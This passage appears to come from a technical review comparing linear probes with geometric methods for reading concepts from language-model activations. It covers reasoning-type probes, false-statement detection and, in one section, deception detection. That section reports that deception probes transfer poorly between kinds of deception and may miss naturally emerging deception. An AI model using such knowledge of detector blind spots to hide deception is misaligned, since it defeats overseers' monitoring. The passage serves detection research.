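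*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly uses linear probes to read a curve, in this case a language model's representation of the mean of a set of numbers. It trains one probe for each of several means from 300 to 700. The probes separate these values at every layer, and interpolating between two probes gives a usable probe for the values in between. Because the representation is curved but nearly straight over short stretches, a single direction for the mean is valid only over a limited range.

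On this view, curvature refutes only the claim that a concept has one direction, and is compatible with the looser version of the linear representation hypothesis.

The reply requires labels for the concept, though, whereas building a neighbour graph does not. It also becomes uninformative if the number of probes is unrestricted. Kutluozen and Internò (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that any sufficiently rich set of features allows a linear probe to succeed in the limit, even if the features are random. When a probe scores highly, the concept's subspace may therefore dominate the activations, or it may be a small part of a much larger curved shape. They argue that the rest of the shape affects how well a model generalises to new kinds of data.

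How much a straight-line method can lose depends on the noise. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate the loss for two groups on a sphere. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between them, which never exceeds the sphere's diameter. Their formula for the resulting ceiling on the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is

Φ(√2 · R / σ)

where R is the radius, σ the spread within each group along the line between them, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Even if the spread is half the radius, the ceiling is 0.998. It becomes noticeable only when the spread is about as large as the sphere itself, and in that case a neighbour graph would also struggle to follow the surface. Curvature is therefore unlikely to defeat a linear probe that only has to separate two compact groups.

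Predicting a number is harder. *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation* (2026) applies linear probes to galaxy embeddings from five models. When the embeddings curve, the probe's predictions curve too, which reduces the error if the property being predicted curves the same way and increases it if not. The probes were least accurate around dim galaxies, which an overall score would hide. The study recommends reporting accuracy by neighbourhood and tuning the penalty on large weights, since too strong a penalty flattens the predictions. About half of the curvature estimated in the study was noise.

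### When both kinds of measure detect the dataset

Clear separation can be misleading in the same way with both kinds of method. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. They labelled three benchmarks deductive, inductive and abductive (inference to the best explanation), and took 250 problems from each.

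At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The geometric measures also separated the three groups, which formed regions with intrinsic dimensions of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6. Based on distances to neighbours, fewer than 1.5% of points fell inside another group's region.

But each type came from a different benchmark, so any difference in topic, wording or layout would separate them equally well. Sahoo and colleagues ran six checks.

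| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe predicts the benchmark instead of the reasoning type | 100% |
| Probe uses only the number of answer options | 33.3% |
| Probe uses only the two benchmarks with four options | Nearly 100% |
| Probe after removal of benchmark, number of options and answer length | About 33.5% (chance is 33.3%) |
| Written reasoning matches a description of the intended type | 42.5% (chance is 33.3%) |
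| Steering between types corrects wrong answers | 40.0%, against 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286) |

The first check shows that the experiment can't distinguish reasoning type from benchmark, because the two labels are identical. The second is puzzling because the number of options alone should allow 67% accuracy, since one benchmark has two options and the others have four. The third rules out the number of options as the only cue.

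Sahoo and colleagues treat the fall to chance as their main result and conclude that the separation is entirely due to format. But they removed the benchmark's identity by subtracting each group's average activation. Once all groups have the same average, a linear probe can't separate them, whatever made them different. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model did have three modes of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this control may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work remove only the number of options and answer length.

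The control is even less informative about intrinsic dimension. Subtracting the same average from every point in a group doesn't change the distances between them, so this part of the control leaves the group's dimension unchanged. Differences in dimension could come from the variety of topics in each benchmark or from the reasoning, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

The last two checks are weak evidence for a uniform way of reasoning. The comparison with descriptions relies on cosine similarity to three short texts. The steering test used at most 15 problems, too few to detect a moderate effect.

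The study therefore shows that 100% accuracy and clean geometric separation do not establish that a model has distinct modes of reasoning, though such modes may still exist. Control tasks would not have solved the problem, because the probe had found a real difference rather than memorising its labels. Researchers could solve it by varying the type of reasoning within one benchmark while keeping the topics and layout the same. Tests of coherence and containment would need the same design, since neighbours from one benchmark also share its format.

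### Detecting false statements

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared linear and geometric methods for detecting false answers. They used 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers, and recorded the activation at the end of each answer. Across 11 models, linear probes had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97.

For a direct comparison, they reduced the activations to eight dimensions and applied several classifiers to the same training and test questions. The centroid method assigns an answer to the class with the nearer average. The neighbour method takes a vote among the 10 nearest points. The convex hull method measures the distance to the smallest convex region around each class, and the kernel method allows a curved boundary. The table gives the AUC for five of the models.

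| Model | Linear probe | Centroid | Mahalanobis | Neighbours | Kernel | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.757 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.714 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.779 | 0.746 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.857 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.808 |

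Nearest neighbours did about as well as the linear probe or slightly worse. Cho and colleagues state that all methods come within 0.02 of the probe, but the convex hull method is 0.02 to 0.05 worse in these models. In a separate comparison, a local-density method scored 0.701, against 0.773 for the probe. The centroid method, which also has a flat boundary, matched or beat the probe. Using two or three averages per class instead of one lowered the AUC by 0.013 to 0.024, so each class seems to form a single cluster.

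Local intrinsic dimension did worst in this test, with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58. Yin and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that the dimension around an answer's activation indicates whether the answer is true. The method uses no labels, which puts it at a disadvantage against a trained probe, but a score so close to guessing has little practical value.

The classifiers had equal data and labels, but the setting favoured linear methods. Cho and colleagues chose the eight dimensions by their covariance with the correct labels. This choice emphasises differences between class averages and may discard curved structure. They showed that the difference between averages also works in the full activations, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91. A vote among neighbours in the full activations would be a fairer test of geometric methods.

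*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) provides similar evidence. Two kinds of linear classifier were more accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones than a small neural network, which could have used a curved boundary.

Linear probes failed when the type of question changed. In Cho and colleagues' study, probes trained only on the misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether neighbours or local dimension transfer better to new types of question, where linear probes have the most room for improvement.

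### Detecting deception

Deception involves more than a false statement, and a single direction captures it less well. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) rejects a single universal direction in all four models it tested. One dimension gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.80, and good results required at least five. The probes did not transfer between kinds of deception. However, the study found no organised subspace beyond what shuffled data would produce. It concludes that a detector must combine many weak cues, which a linear probe can do if its training data cover enough kinds of deception.

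In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) claims the opposite, that deception which emerges naturally over a conversation leaves geometric signatures that linear probes miss. He argues that earlier probes succeeded because researchers had deliberately trained the deception into their models, which may have made it unusually easy to separate. This is plausible, but it needs a direct test in which a linear probe and a geometric measure are fitted to the same conversations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a suitable sequence of methods, from linear to nonlinear classifiers, to which neighbour and path measures could be added.

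A linear probe's failure is not, by itself, evidence of curvature. Hai and Li show that a probe for demographic information separates sentences almost perfectly when every sentence contains an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she". In their example of a realistic text collection, where about 70% of sentences contain no marker, the AUC drops to 0.70. Nonlinear probes have the same limit, because unmarked sentences contain nothing to detect. Deceptive passages may be similarly rare within a long conversation.

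### Gains under equal conditions

The persona distances show the clearest gain when the methods compared use equal data and labels, but they have not been tested with the layer tuned equally for each method. Most of that gain depends on weighting directions locally. In supervised detection of false statements, neighbour and hull methods showed no clear gain over a linear probe. The Manifold Probe recovers more information about a concept than a single linear probe, but it does so by adding linear probes.

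The comparison should account for how many labels each method needs. A linear method could learn weights for the persona distances from some of the triplets and be scored on the rest. Even if it exceeded 68%, the graph distance could still be useful, because it needs triplets only for tuning. Geometric measures have a better case where labels are scarce, as in the retrieval of satellite embeddings, which needed only a list of neighbours. To test for an advantage there, researchers could give both methods 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples and report where the linear method catches up. Cho and colleagues' centroid method is a strong baseline, since on GPT-2 it reached 90% of its full AUC with only 25 labels.
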